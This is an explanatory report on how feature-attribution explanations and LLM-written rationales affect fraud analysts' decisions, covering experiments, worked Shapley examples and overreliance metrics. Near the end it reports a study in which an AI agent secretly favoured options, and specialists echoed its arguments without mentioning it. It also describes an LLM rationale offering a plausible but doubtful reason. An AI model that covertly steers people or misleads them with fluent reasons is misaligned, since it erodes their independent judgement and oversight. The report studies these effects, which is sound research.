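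The software measures how much the score changes when the model learns the value of one feature. That change depends on which other features the model already knows, so the software averages it over every sequence in which the model could learn them. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the formula (XAI stands for explainable AI):

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

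Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, d is the number of features, and S is a set of features that does not include i. The sum runs over every such set. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's average score when only those features are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose a model has only two features: whether the addresses match, and whether the account has used the device before. An ordinary order has matching addresses and a familiar device, while the order under review has neither.

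| What differs from an ordinary order | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 |
| Addresses | 380 |
| Device | 450 |
| Addresses and device | 610 |

With two features there are two sequences, so each change counts for half:

Addresses: ½ × (380 − 300) + ½ × (610 − 450) = 40 + 80 = 120

Device: ½ × (450 − 300) + ½ × (610 − 380) = 75 + 115 = 190

The two contributions add up to 310 points, the difference between this order's score and the ordinary order's. The analyst would see the unfamiliar device as the main reason for the score and the addresses as the second.

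The model can't leave a feature blank, so the software has to fill in a value for anything it treats as unknown. The example used the values of an ordinary order, but the software could use values from randomly chosen past orders instead. Suppose half of the merchant's orders come from an unfamiliar device, a tenth have addresses that differ, and the two are unrelated. The average order then scores 387. Knowing only that the addresses differ gives an average of 495, and knowing only that the device is unfamiliar gives 466:

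Addresses: ½ × (495 − 387) + ½ × (610 − 466) = 126

Device: ½ × (466 − 387) + ½ × (610 − 495) = 97

The addresses are now the main reason, although the order, the model and the score are the same. Both answers are correct, but one compares the order with an ordinary order and the other with the average of all orders. An analyst who does not know which comparison the software makes could easily misread the list.

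Real models have many more features. The merchant's has 111, which gives about 2.6 × 10³³ possible sets, too many to go through one by one. TreeSHAP avoids going through them all by using the structure of the decision trees, and other versions estimate the answer from a sample of sets.

### Two other methods

LIME makes thousands of altered copies of an order and records the model's score for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum that roughly reproduces the scores of the copies most like the original, and uses the weights as the explanation. The alterations are random, so a second run can give a different explanation unless the software reuses the same random numbers.

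TreeInterpreter follows the order's path down each decision tree. Each question in the tree splits the past orders into smaller groups with different average scores, and TreeInterpreter credits the change in the average to the feature in the question. Suppose the first question is about the device, the second is about the addresses, and the averages along the path are 300, 450 and 610. The device gets 150 points and the addresses get 160. In a tree where the addresses come first, the averages might be 300, 380 and 610, so the addresses would get 80 points and the device 230. Shapley values average the points over both sequences, which gives the addresses 120 points and the device 190, as in the first example.

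The methods often attribute the same score to different features. Jesus and colleagues compared the six features that each method ranked as most important for the merchant's orders. SHAP and TreeInterpreter had 53% of these features in common, LIME and SHAP 41%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter only 23.5%, or between one and two of the six. LIME's explanations were also repetitive. They used only 34 of the 111 features, and one feature appeared in nearly 90% of them.

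Like a deepfake detector's heatmap, all three methods describe how the model reached its result, and none adds evidence about whether the order is fraudulent. If a thief and a customer buying a present place orders with identical details, both orders get the same score and the same explanation. An analyst who treats the explanation as a further sign of fraud counts the same evidence twice.

### Three analysts and a sample that was half fraud

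Jesus and colleagues tested the three methods on the merchant's own analysts, using real orders from the review band. They changed the mix so that half the orders were fraudulent. The analysts could approve or decline an order but not escalate it. They first judged 200 orders from the details alone, then 200 with the fraud score, and finally 900 with the score and an explanation, 300 for each method. Each explanation listed six features, in red if they pushed the score towards fraud and in green if they pushed it away.

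| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

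The score made the analysts faster, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, no better than a coin toss. With explanations, they regained more than half of the lost accuracy. Both changes are uncertain. The drop had a p-value of 0.08, which Jesus and colleagues counted as significant because they had set their threshold at 0.10. The recovery was not significant even at that threshold, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as if it were.

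The catch rates and false alarm rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.64 with the details alone, 0.18 with the score, and between 0.48 and 0.68 with explanations. This suggests that with LIME or SHAP, the analysts could tell fraud from honest orders about as well as they could with no help. Their accuracy may have been lower mainly because they approved more orders, which greatly reduces accuracy when half the orders are fraudulent.

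All three analysts also judged the same small set of orders, about an eighth of the total. Jesus and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. It was 0.41 with the details alone, −0.02 with the score, 0.53 with LIME, 0.30 with TreeInterpreter and 0.15 with SHAP. LIME may have produced the most agreement because it kept showing the analysts the same few features. But the set was too small to be sure, and the analysts could agree and still be wrong.

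After each explanation, the analysts rated how useful it was. They rated TreeInterpreter most positively and were least likely to say that LIME had helped them decide faster. They did decide fastest with TreeInterpreter and slowest with LIME. Their accuracy was lowest with TreeInterpreter, but the differences in accuracy between the three methods could be due to chance.

### A more realistic test, with placebos

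Amarasinghe and colleagues ran a second experiment with the same three analysts, using only orders they had not seen before. This time 15% of the orders were fraudulent, matching the true rate for orders under review. The analysts judged 500 orders under each condition and could escalate an order, as they can at work. After every decision, including decisions made without an explanation, they rated their confidence and the quality of the information, so the researchers could measure what explanations added.

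Two of the seven conditions were placebos. In one, the explanation listed features picked at random from the model's inputs. In the other, it listed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of the internet address, each with a random colour. Analysts should do worse with the placebos than with real explanations if the content of real explanations is what helps, and just as well if explanations help only by making people stop and think.

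The researchers also changed how they counted mistakes. Accuracy treats a missed fraud and a blocked customer as equally bad, and a $10 order as no less important than a $1,000 one. Percent dollar regret is instead the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions:

Percent dollar regret = [ Σ blocked honest orders (β + δλ) × v + Σ missed frauds α × v ] / Σ all honest orders (1 + λ) × v

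Here v is the value of the order, and the other symbols are the researchers' estimates: α = 3 for the cost of a missed fraud, λ = 3 for a customer's future business, β = 0.5 for the chance of losing the sale, and δ = 0.1 for the chance of losing the customer. The paper prints α as −3, but the formula adds up losses, so α must be positive. On a $100 order, these values give the losses described earlier, $300 for a missed fraud and $80 for a blocked honest order. An honest order that goes through earns (1 + 3) × $100 = $400, including future business.

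This makes it possible to compare the analysts with a merchant that employs none and approves everything in the review band. If all orders had the same value, 15 of every 100 would be missed frauds and the regret would be:

(15 × $300) / (85 × $400) = $4,500 / $34,000 ≈ 13%

Declining everything would give 20%. The analysts with the score achieved 8.9%, so on orders of $100 they would save the merchant about $15 per order, before wages, compared with approving everything. This comparison is rough because real orders differ in value. The analysts would look worse than approving everything if judged by accuracy, because they were right 82% of the time and approving everything would be right 85% of the time.

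### What the score and the explanations changed

| What the analysts saw | Percent dollar regret | Average time | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
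| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

The score cut the average time per order from 79 to 51 seconds. Much of this reduction came from fewer escalations. The averages appear to include the ten minutes that the researchers counted for each escalation, which adds about 35 seconds to the average without the score (5.9% of 600 seconds) and 13 seconds to the average with it. Excluding that time, the analysts took about 44 seconds per order with the details alone and 38 seconds with the score.

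The score also raised accuracy from 77% to 82%, because analysts blocked fewer honest customers, but it hardly changed the number of frauds they caught. Since a missed fraud costs much more than a blocked customer, regret fell by only 0.6 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model relies on much the same signals as the analysts, so the score helps them reach the same conclusion sooner.

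Explanations did not improve the decisions on any measure. Analysts took about 16 seconds longer per order with TreeSHAP and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter than with the score alone. These delays remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the three analysts. The six-second delay with LIME could be due to chance.

The placebos did about as well as the real explanations. Regret was 9.0% with random features and 9.7% with irrelevant facts, and it did not differ significantly between any of the seven conditions. The researchers repeated the calculation with other costs, for example with a missed fraud costing from one to six times the value of the order, and again found no significant difference.

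Even so, the real explanations made the analysts more confident in their decisions. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the details alone and 24% with the score. With explanations, the figure was 27% for TreeSHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME, though the increase for TreeSHAP could be due to chance. They also rated the information as high quality for 54% of orders with the score and for 60% to 68% with a real explanation.

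The analysts could tell that the placebo explanations were poor. Their confidence fell back to about the level with the score alone, and they rated the information as worse than the order details alone, although they still had those details and the score. But they did not escalate more orders. Their confidence seems to have depended on whether the explanation looked sensible, and it had little to do with whether their decisions were right.

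### What three people can show

The merchant had only three analysts, so the researchers could not assign different people to different conditions. Instead, they randomly assigned orders to conditions and showed the details first, then the score, then the explanations. Practice may therefore account for some of the time saved with the score. It can't explain all of the rise in confidence, because confidence fell again with the placebos, which came last.

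The sequence may also have affected the comparison between explanations. Analysts took longer with TreeSHAP, the first method they saw, than with random features. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that by the end the analysts had learned to ignore explanations. Escalations could also explain the difference. Without the ten minutes added for escalation, the average is about 48 seconds with TreeSHAP and 49 with random features, so the analysts seem to have spent about as long on the orders themselves.

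The experiment was also too small to rule out that explanations made analysts worse at catching fraud. Each condition contained about 75 frauds. The analysts caught roughly 37 of them with the score alone and 29 to 30 with each kind of real explanation. A difference of eight frauds could be chance, but if it is real, explanations made analysts miss about a fifth of the frauds they would otherwise have caught. Analysts also declined significantly fewer orders with TreeSHAP and LIME than with the score alone, which is consistent with missing more fraud.

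The score lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by almost 6 in the second. The share of fraud may explain part of this difference. With only the order details, the analysts declined about 26% of orders in the first experiment and 22% in the second, although fraud was more than three times as common in the first. They seem to have declined roughly the share they were used to. That guarantees many missed frauds in a sample that is half fraud, so the second experiment is the better guide to their real work.

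The experiment still differed from live reviewing. One analyst found it much less stressful because there were fewer orders to review in the time available. Analysts normally receive regular feedback on their mistakes, but here they had none, so they could not learn when to trust an explanation. At least some of them also checked the facts in the explanations more carefully than they might have at work, which could account for part of the delay.

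In interviews afterwards, the three analysts described different habits. One used explanations to decide which details to examine, but took them seriously only if they kept matching experience. Another stopped using explanations that made no sense and worked faster as a result. The third read explanations carefully and double-checked them. The analysts wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been in the past and whether the reasons matched their team's practice. One asked for all the important facts in a single window, without scrolling.

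Neither experiment measured overrides, because a score in the review band comes without a recommendation for analysts to override. The results show whether the analysts' decisions were right, but not whether an explanation helped them notice that the model was wrong.

### A larger group with the same result

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 people, including some professional fraud analysts, complete a total of 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from a real fraud system and four public datasets on subjects such as credit and maternal health. Each person saw some cases with no explanation and others with Shapley values, which the researchers calculated in eight ways that differ in how they fill in unknown features. The screen showed the score, a bar chart of each feature's contribution and short written reasons. Participants did not know which version they were seeing.

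None of the eight versions made people more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident. The study mixed its conditions at random, which is an advantage over the fixed sequence at the merchant, but its main results combine professionals with other participants and fraud with other topics. Although the researchers adjusted for experience, the result is still weaker evidence about fraud analysts than one would expect from the number of reviews.

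They describe the result as a risk of automation bias. The warning is reasonable, but higher confidence alone doesn't prove that people accept the system's output without checking it, because a person can also feel more confident about overriding it. To settle the question, researchers would have to count separately how often people followed the model when it was right and when it was wrong.

In the experiment, the automatic tests that developers use to choose between explanations were also poor predictors of whether people found an explanation clear or felt confident in their decision. A bank that chooses an explanation by its test results therefore still does not know whether it will help staff. One test removes features from a case in order of importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Another measures how far an explanation concentrates on a few features. It divides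 the total of the contributions, ignoring their signs, by the square root of the sum of their squares, and a lower result counts as simpler. Contributions of 190 and 120 points give 1.38, while 300 and 10 give 1.03.

### What students did with alerts

An earlier test comes closer to measuring overrides, though its participants were not analysts. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) wanted to know whether SHAP would help fraud analysts recognise false alerts, but they tested 159 people, mostly students, on simpler subjects than fraud. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates saw ten predictions that a person earned more than $50,000 a year and decided whether each was correct, so calling a prediction wrong meant overriding the model.

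The students judged each case first with the model's confidence score and then again with a SHAP explanation added. Their accuracy was 59% without the explanation and 61% with it. A statistical test ruled out a difference of more than five points, which is a stronger result than failing to find an effect. But corrective and detrimental overrides could both have risen with little change in accuracy.

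The explanations did influence how people reasoned. In a second experiment, 57 people judged predictions about school grades. For one pupil, 2 of 20 people without an explanation mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of 29 who saw that absences had contributed strongly to the prediction. But people who saw explanations were not significantly more accurate. Students in the first experiment also wrote that they trusted a prediction more when its explanation was plausible and mentally adjusted the score when the explanation seemed odd. Apart from the facts of the case, they relied most on the model's confidence score.

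In *Drilling into dashboards*, a study of credit card alerts, Morar, Baber and colleagues (2019) gave participants a dashboard of relevant facts and a computer's suggestion about which fraud pattern a transaction fitted. These participants also adapted their decisions to the computer's stated confidence. They opened unnecessary windows but used their time efficiently, and such extra checking could reveal something the system has missed. Following the computer's confidence is useful only if that confidence is well calibrated, and Weerts and colleagues warn that raw model scores often are not.

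### Showing past cases instead of reasons

The merchant's analysts wanted to know how reliable explanations had been in the past. A method tried at Rabobank, a large Dutch bank, provides something close to that. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) describes a screen that shows the past cases most similar to the current alert as dots. A dot's colour shows whether the case really was fraud, and its distance from the alert shows how similar the case is. If most of the nearest cases were legitimate, the analyst has a reason to doubt the alert.

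Unlike a feature attribution, this display includes real outcomes, so it can show that the model tends to be wrong about a certain kind of case. The software can compare either the facts of two cases or their SHAP values. With SHAP values, two payments count as similar when the model scored them for similar reasons, even if the payments look different.

The researchers first tested the idea without people. They assumed that an analyst would estimate the chance of fraud from the past cases and give closer ones more weight:

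estimated chance of fraud = Σ (1 / distance, for past frauds) / Σ (1 / distance, for all cases shown)

Suppose the screen shows a fraud at distance 1 and honest payments at distances 2 and 4. The estimate is 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or about 57%, although only one of the three cases was fraud. On Rabobank's fraud data, such estimates mostly ranked alerts better than the model's own confidence did, provided the screen showed at least about 20 cases. Comparing SHAP values usually worked best. But on one of the three public collections, the estimates did worse than the model.

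A real analyst may not weigh 20 dots as consistently as a formula. Four fraud analysts at the bank tried the screen and rated its usefulness 5.64 out of 7 on average, but nobody measured whether it improved their decisions. The method also depends on the bank knowing how past cases ended, and a bank may never find out for some of them.

### Written rationales at a Singapore bank

Language models can turn a feature attribution into a written rationale, which is easier to read than a chart, but there is little evidence on how these rationales affect analysts' decisions. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation, collected up to May 2026. Only three contained evidence from people who used the systems.

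*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Singapore bank OCBC uses daily to find money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. A model made of decision trees scores each customer on 280 features, and TreeSHAP calculates how much each feature contributed to the score. A language model then receives the ten largest contributions and writes a short list of warning signs for the analyst.

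Three full-time analysts used the system for a month. They confirmed 89% of its alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the bank's old rules, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. If they reviewed every alert, they confirmed about 269 mules, up from 129 under the old rules. The researchers credit the new scoring model. This is reasonable because the scoring model decides which customers to flag before the language model writes anything.

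However, the analysts who confirmed the alerts had read the rationales, so a rationale that made them more willing to agree would also have raised the 89% figure. The bank could test this by hiding the rationale for a random half of the alerts and comparing the analysts' decisions in both halves with whether each alert was later found to be fraud.

The analysts preferred the written rationales. An early version of the system showed SHAP charts, which analysts found slow to read and hard to understand without knowing how the bank had defined each feature. In feedback sessions, they said the rationales took less effort and helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible. They also valued warnings about behaviour they did not usually monitor. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether analysts were faster or more accurate with rationales than with charts or the score alone.

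The rationales also contain mistakes that the charts would not. Evaluators rated three language models on 20 alerts, and the one the bank chose scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy, against 3.65 and 2.55 for the others. The most common errors were exaggerating contributions, sometimes tenfold, and misunderstanding the ratio between incoming and outgoing money. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the test could not show how the rationales read when the alert is false.

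In one published example, the language model gave a doubtful reason that sounds convincing. It wrote that the "entity" had been around for more than 32 years, and that this could point to the use of established accounts for illicit purposes. The scoring model's most influential feature is the number of days since the customer was born, so the 32 years may be the customer's age. The analyst confirmed that this customer was a mule, so the alert was right, but on a false alert the same sentence would give the analyst a bad reason to agree.

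The bank makes this more likely by instructing the language model to find suspicious patterns that explain the score. It does not ask the model for facts that count against the score, although a SHAP chart would show factors that lower it as well as those that raise it. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) propose that rationales for money-laundering alerts list supporting and contradicting evidence separately, but they tested the idea only on synthetic data.

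## Why explanations can raise agreement without improving overrides

If a system is usually right, reviewers can become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often, so higher accuracy doesn't prove that they are catching more of its mistakes. The experiments with fraud analysts did not separate the cases where the system was right from those where it was wrong. The evidence on this therefore comes from other tasks, such as judging the prices of used cars, and mostly from lay volunteers.

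### Four outcomes instead of one score

Suppose a system makes a recommendation on each of 100 cases, and 80 of the recommendations are right. Without explanations, reviewers follow the right recommendations 90% of the time and the wrong ones 80% of the time. With explanations, these rates rise to 96% and 92%.

| Outcome | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 72 | 76.8 |
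| Right advice rejected (detrimental override) | 8 | 3.2 |
| Wrong advice followed (overreliance) | 16 | 18.4 |
| Wrong advice rejected (corrective override) | 4 | 1.6 |
| **Correct decisions** | **76** | **78.4** |

Accuracy rises from 76% to 78.4%, but reviewers now correct only 1.6 of the system's 20 mistakes instead of 4. The system alone would have scored 80, because the reviewers' overrides do more harm than good:

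reviewers' correct decisions = system's correct decisions + corrective overrides − detrimental overrides

Without explanations, that is 80 + 4 − 8 = 76. With them, it is 80 + 1.6 − 3.2 = 78.4. Reviewers beat the system only if more than half of their overrides are right. In this example, reviewers override less often when they have explanations, but a third of their overrides are right either way.

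The gain in accuracy also depends on how often the system is right. These explanations add 6 correct decisions for every 100 pieces of right advice and lose 12 for every 100 pieces of wrong advice, so they help only if the system is right more than two-thirds of the time. If it were right in 60 of 100 cases, the explanations would lower the accuracy of decisions from 62% to 60.8%. Fraud analysts mostly see the cases that the system is least sure about, where it may be well below its overall accuracy.

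Explanations can also raise accuracy while costing the merchant money. Suppose all the overrides concern $100 orders that the system recommended approving, and that a missed fraud costs the online merchant an estimated $300 and a refused honest order $80. Per 100 orders, reviewers with explanations miss 2.4 more frauds, which costs $720, and refuse 4.8 fewer honest customers, which saves $384, so the merchant is $336 worse off.

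### Measuring whether advice changed a decision

The simplest measures are the share of wrong advice that people follow and the share of right advice that they reject. In the example without explanations, these are 80% and 10%. But neither measures whether the advice changed anyone's mind. A reviewer who decides to decline an honest order before seeing the system recommend the same still counts as having followed wrong advice.

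Many researchers therefore ask for one answer before the advice and another after it. Two measures use only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that they keep despite wrong advice:

RAIR = wrong first answers corrected / all wrong first answers that met right advice

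RSR = right first answers kept / all right first answers that met wrong advice

An ideal reviewer would score 1 on both measures. Suppose a reviewer's first answer is wrong in 20 of the 80 cases where the system is right, and the reviewer corrects 12 of them. RAIR is 12/20, or 0.6. In the 20 cases where the system is wrong, the reviewer starts with the right answer in 10 and keeps it in 7, so RSR is 7/10, or 0.7. Neither measure counts the other 70 cases, where the reviewer and system agreed from the start, including 10 where both were wrong.

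*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and 10 reported relative AI reliance (RAIR). Twenty of the studies used people without expertise in the task.

Surveys of trust cannot replace these counts. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is a behaviour rather than a feeling. People may follow a system to save time or effort, so an analyst who distrusts the fraud score may still follow it when the queue is long.

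### Used cars and false reassurance

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) counted all four outcomes. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, who had bought or assessed used cars before but were not professional dealers, whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw a language model's recommendation, which was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw a written explanation, a third saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and the other on the car's specifications, and a fourth saw both additions. The table gives shares of all decisions.

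| Outcome | Recommendation only | Plus separate verdicts | Plus explanation | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 50.8% | 54.1% | 53.9% | 58.0% |
| Right advice rejected | 24.2% | 20.9% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| Wrong advice followed | 14.1% | 15.9% | 15.0% | 16.1% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10.9% | 9.1% | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| **Correct decisions** | **61.8%** | **63.1%** | **63.9%** | **66.9%** |

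Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because people followed more of the right advice. Corrective overrides fell slightly, although this could be due to chance. People were hardly better at telling right advice from wrong. Their sensitivity (d′, with "follow" as the response) was about 0.31 with the recommendation alone and 0.38 with both additions. Every group would have done better by accepting every recommendation, since about two-thirds of all overrides were wrong.

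Explanations alone had a milder effect than the full package. In the two comparisons that tested them, people followed 74.6% of right advice with explanations, up from 69.9% without. They rejected 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference too small to count as evidence of harm. The explanations therefore improved accuracy without helping people find errors. Mishra and colleagues call this the "blind-adherence paradox", a term from earlier work by Schoeffer and colleagues.

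The separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications did more harm. When the two verdicts matched, showing them reassured people and cut the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the recommendation was right equally often whether the verdicts matched or not. When the verdicts differed, showing them had no effect, although the researchers had expected the disagreement to warn people.

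Both verdicts came from the same language model, so they could share the same mistake. A fraud screen could mislead an analyst in the same way if it lists the device, address and payment history as separate grounds for suspicion when one model has weighed all three. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports related research at MIT that found decisions can get worse when people mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion.

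Overall accuracy can stay about the same while people catch far fewer of an AI's errors. *AI Help Nearly Halved Their Ability to Catch Its Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an experiment by Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people checked an AI's answers, some of them with help from an AI assistant. Accuracy was 62.5% without help, and 61.7% and 64.5% with two different assistants. But people caught 36.7% of the AI's errors on their own and only 20.6% with help. The experiment tested assistance in general, not explanations in particular.

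### Written rationales in a real competition

The largest test of written rationales outside the laboratory took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether 48 proposals should go forward. They worked without AI help, with a recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), reports that 72 of the evaluators were experts and that each evaluator worked under two of the three conditions, assigned at random.

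Evaluators who worked alone reached the same decision as the AI 54% of the time. This rose to about 75% when evaluators saw the AI's recommendation, with or without a rationale, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article from the technology firm Okoone. Overall, the recommendation itself therefore appears to have caused most of the extra agreement.

Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in the newest version of the research, evaluators with rationales were particularly likely to follow the AI when it recommended rejecting a proposal, even when it was wrong. They rejected more proposals that a panel of experts would have put through, and made fewer corrective overrides.

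In the 2025 paper, both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone, but in the newest version, only the recommendation without a rationale improved decisions. Adding a rationale did not improve on the plain recommendation in either version. The benchmark was the judgement of four experts, since nobody yet knew which projects would succeed.

According to Okoone's article, the researchers think rationales could be useful in fraud detection, because an organisation may want its staff to be cautious. That could make sense for the merchant, which loses far more by missing a fraud than by refusing an honest order. But rationales don't reliably make people cautious. The merchant's analysts declined fewer orders with two of the three kinds of feature attribution than with the score alone.

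### How a reason wins agreement

A more persuasive explanation does not necessarily have more effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested rationales that varied in persuasiveness. People relied on the AI somewhat more with rationales than with its predictions alone, but their accuracy was about the same at every level of persuasiveness.

A second experiment, by Cohen and colleagues, suggests a larger effect, but the result is less certain than it first appeared. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes after reading a fluent explanation and 37.5% when they saw only the AI's estimated chance of being right. In a revised analysis, the differences between the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the researchers removed the word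 "persuasion" from their paper.

Explanations may have opposite effects on the same person. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, reports a 2026 experiment in which 200 people classified prices, and measures how often they gave up a right first answer for a system's wrong advice. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer of these mistakes. But people who found it transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both beliefs were associated with more mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but could only measure people's beliefs, so the evidence that those beliefs caused the mistakes is weaker.

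Explanations can also draw attention away from the material people need to check. Eye tracking in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) showed that people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to check. They accepted about as much advice as before, so looking less at the plan did not visibly change their decisions. In fraud work, the danger would be that an analyst reads the reasons and never opens the card's history.

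Advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know, which an analyst usually does by escalating the case. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say “I don't know”*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions on which the AI was wrong. Participants could decline to answer, but those with AI advice available almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without the AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect but did not remove it.

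The merchant's analysts also escalated fewer orders when they saw the fraud score. The score may have given them good reason to drop some of their doubts, or it may only have made them feel more certain.

Reviewers' notes may not reveal the system's influence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal analysis work with an AI agent that secretly favoured one of two defensible options, chosen by coin toss, at each of four decisions. The specialists followed the agent's preference 86% of the time. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Neither option was wrong, so this was not overreliance in the usual sense. But a bank that audits its analysts by reading their written reasons may mistake the system's arguments for the analysts' independent judgement.

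### Overrides in the name of fairness

An explanation can also prompt overrides without making them more accurate. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl showed people short biographies with an AI's recommendation and its keywords, and asked them to judge whether each person described was a teacher or a professor. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the keywords were gendered, such as "he" or "she", than when they related to the job, such as "research". These overrides were no more accurate than the others.

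The gendered keywords gave people a reason to suspect the model of bias, but they did not show that a particular prediction was wrong, since a biased model can still be right about a given person. People who judge fairness by the keywords may also miss real bias, because a model with innocuous keywords can still be unfair.

People can also have reasons other than accuracy to override an AI. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and saw an AI's predictions for real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to override the most profitable recommendation when an explanation showed that the AI penalised women or borrowers who were not white. Some people would accept a lower profit to avoid such discrimination, and whether they should can't be decided by counting correct predictions.

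When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they still asked for predictions but avoided the explanations. Analysts at a bank that pays them by results could avoid explanations for the same reason. If an analyst does notice that a fraud model penalises a nationality, approving one customer won't stop the model from penalising others, so the analyst also needs a way to report the problem to someone who can change the model.

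### When a system flags a rare problem too often

Because fraud is so rare, developers often train models on data with a larger share of fraud than real payments contain. Unless they correct for this afterwards, the model may flag too many honest customers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem with diseases. In the study, 46 lay people decided from symptoms whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with advice from an AI. One AI had learned from equal numbers of cases of each disease, while the other had learned mostly from dengue cases and diagnosed dengue too often.

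| | AI trained on balanced data | AI trained mostly on dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice (RAIR) | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Right first answers kept despite wrong advice (RSR) | 0.58 | 0.75 |

With the biased AI, people resisted wrong advice better but ignored nearly nine in ten chances to correct themselves. Their distrust was partly reasonable, because both AIs gave wrong advice half the time and people had read that dengue was very rare in Europe. In a fraud queue, where false alerts can far outnumber true ones, analysts might similarly learn to dismiss correct alerts.

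As people worked through the cases with the biased AI, they also began to choose dengue more often before they saw its advice. An analyst who sees too many fraud alerts could therefore come to distrust them and still start to see more fraud in ordinary orders. The experiment did not include explanations, but its results suggest that a bank should correct a model's excess of alerts before asking whether better explanations would help.

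### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Some researchers think explanations fail mainly because they give people nothing to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it. They tested this with mazes. Finding the way out of a large maze takes a long time, but if the software draws its route, people can quickly see whether it goes through a wall. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze.

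*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) similarly argues that an explanation helps to the extent that people can use it to confirm or reject the answer. An account of how the system reached its answer seldom lets them do this. That would explain the result of the used-car experiment, where the explanations described the AI's reasoning but added no evidence about the car.

In its simplest form, a check is worth making if:

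chance that the advice is wrong × cost of the mistake > cost of the check

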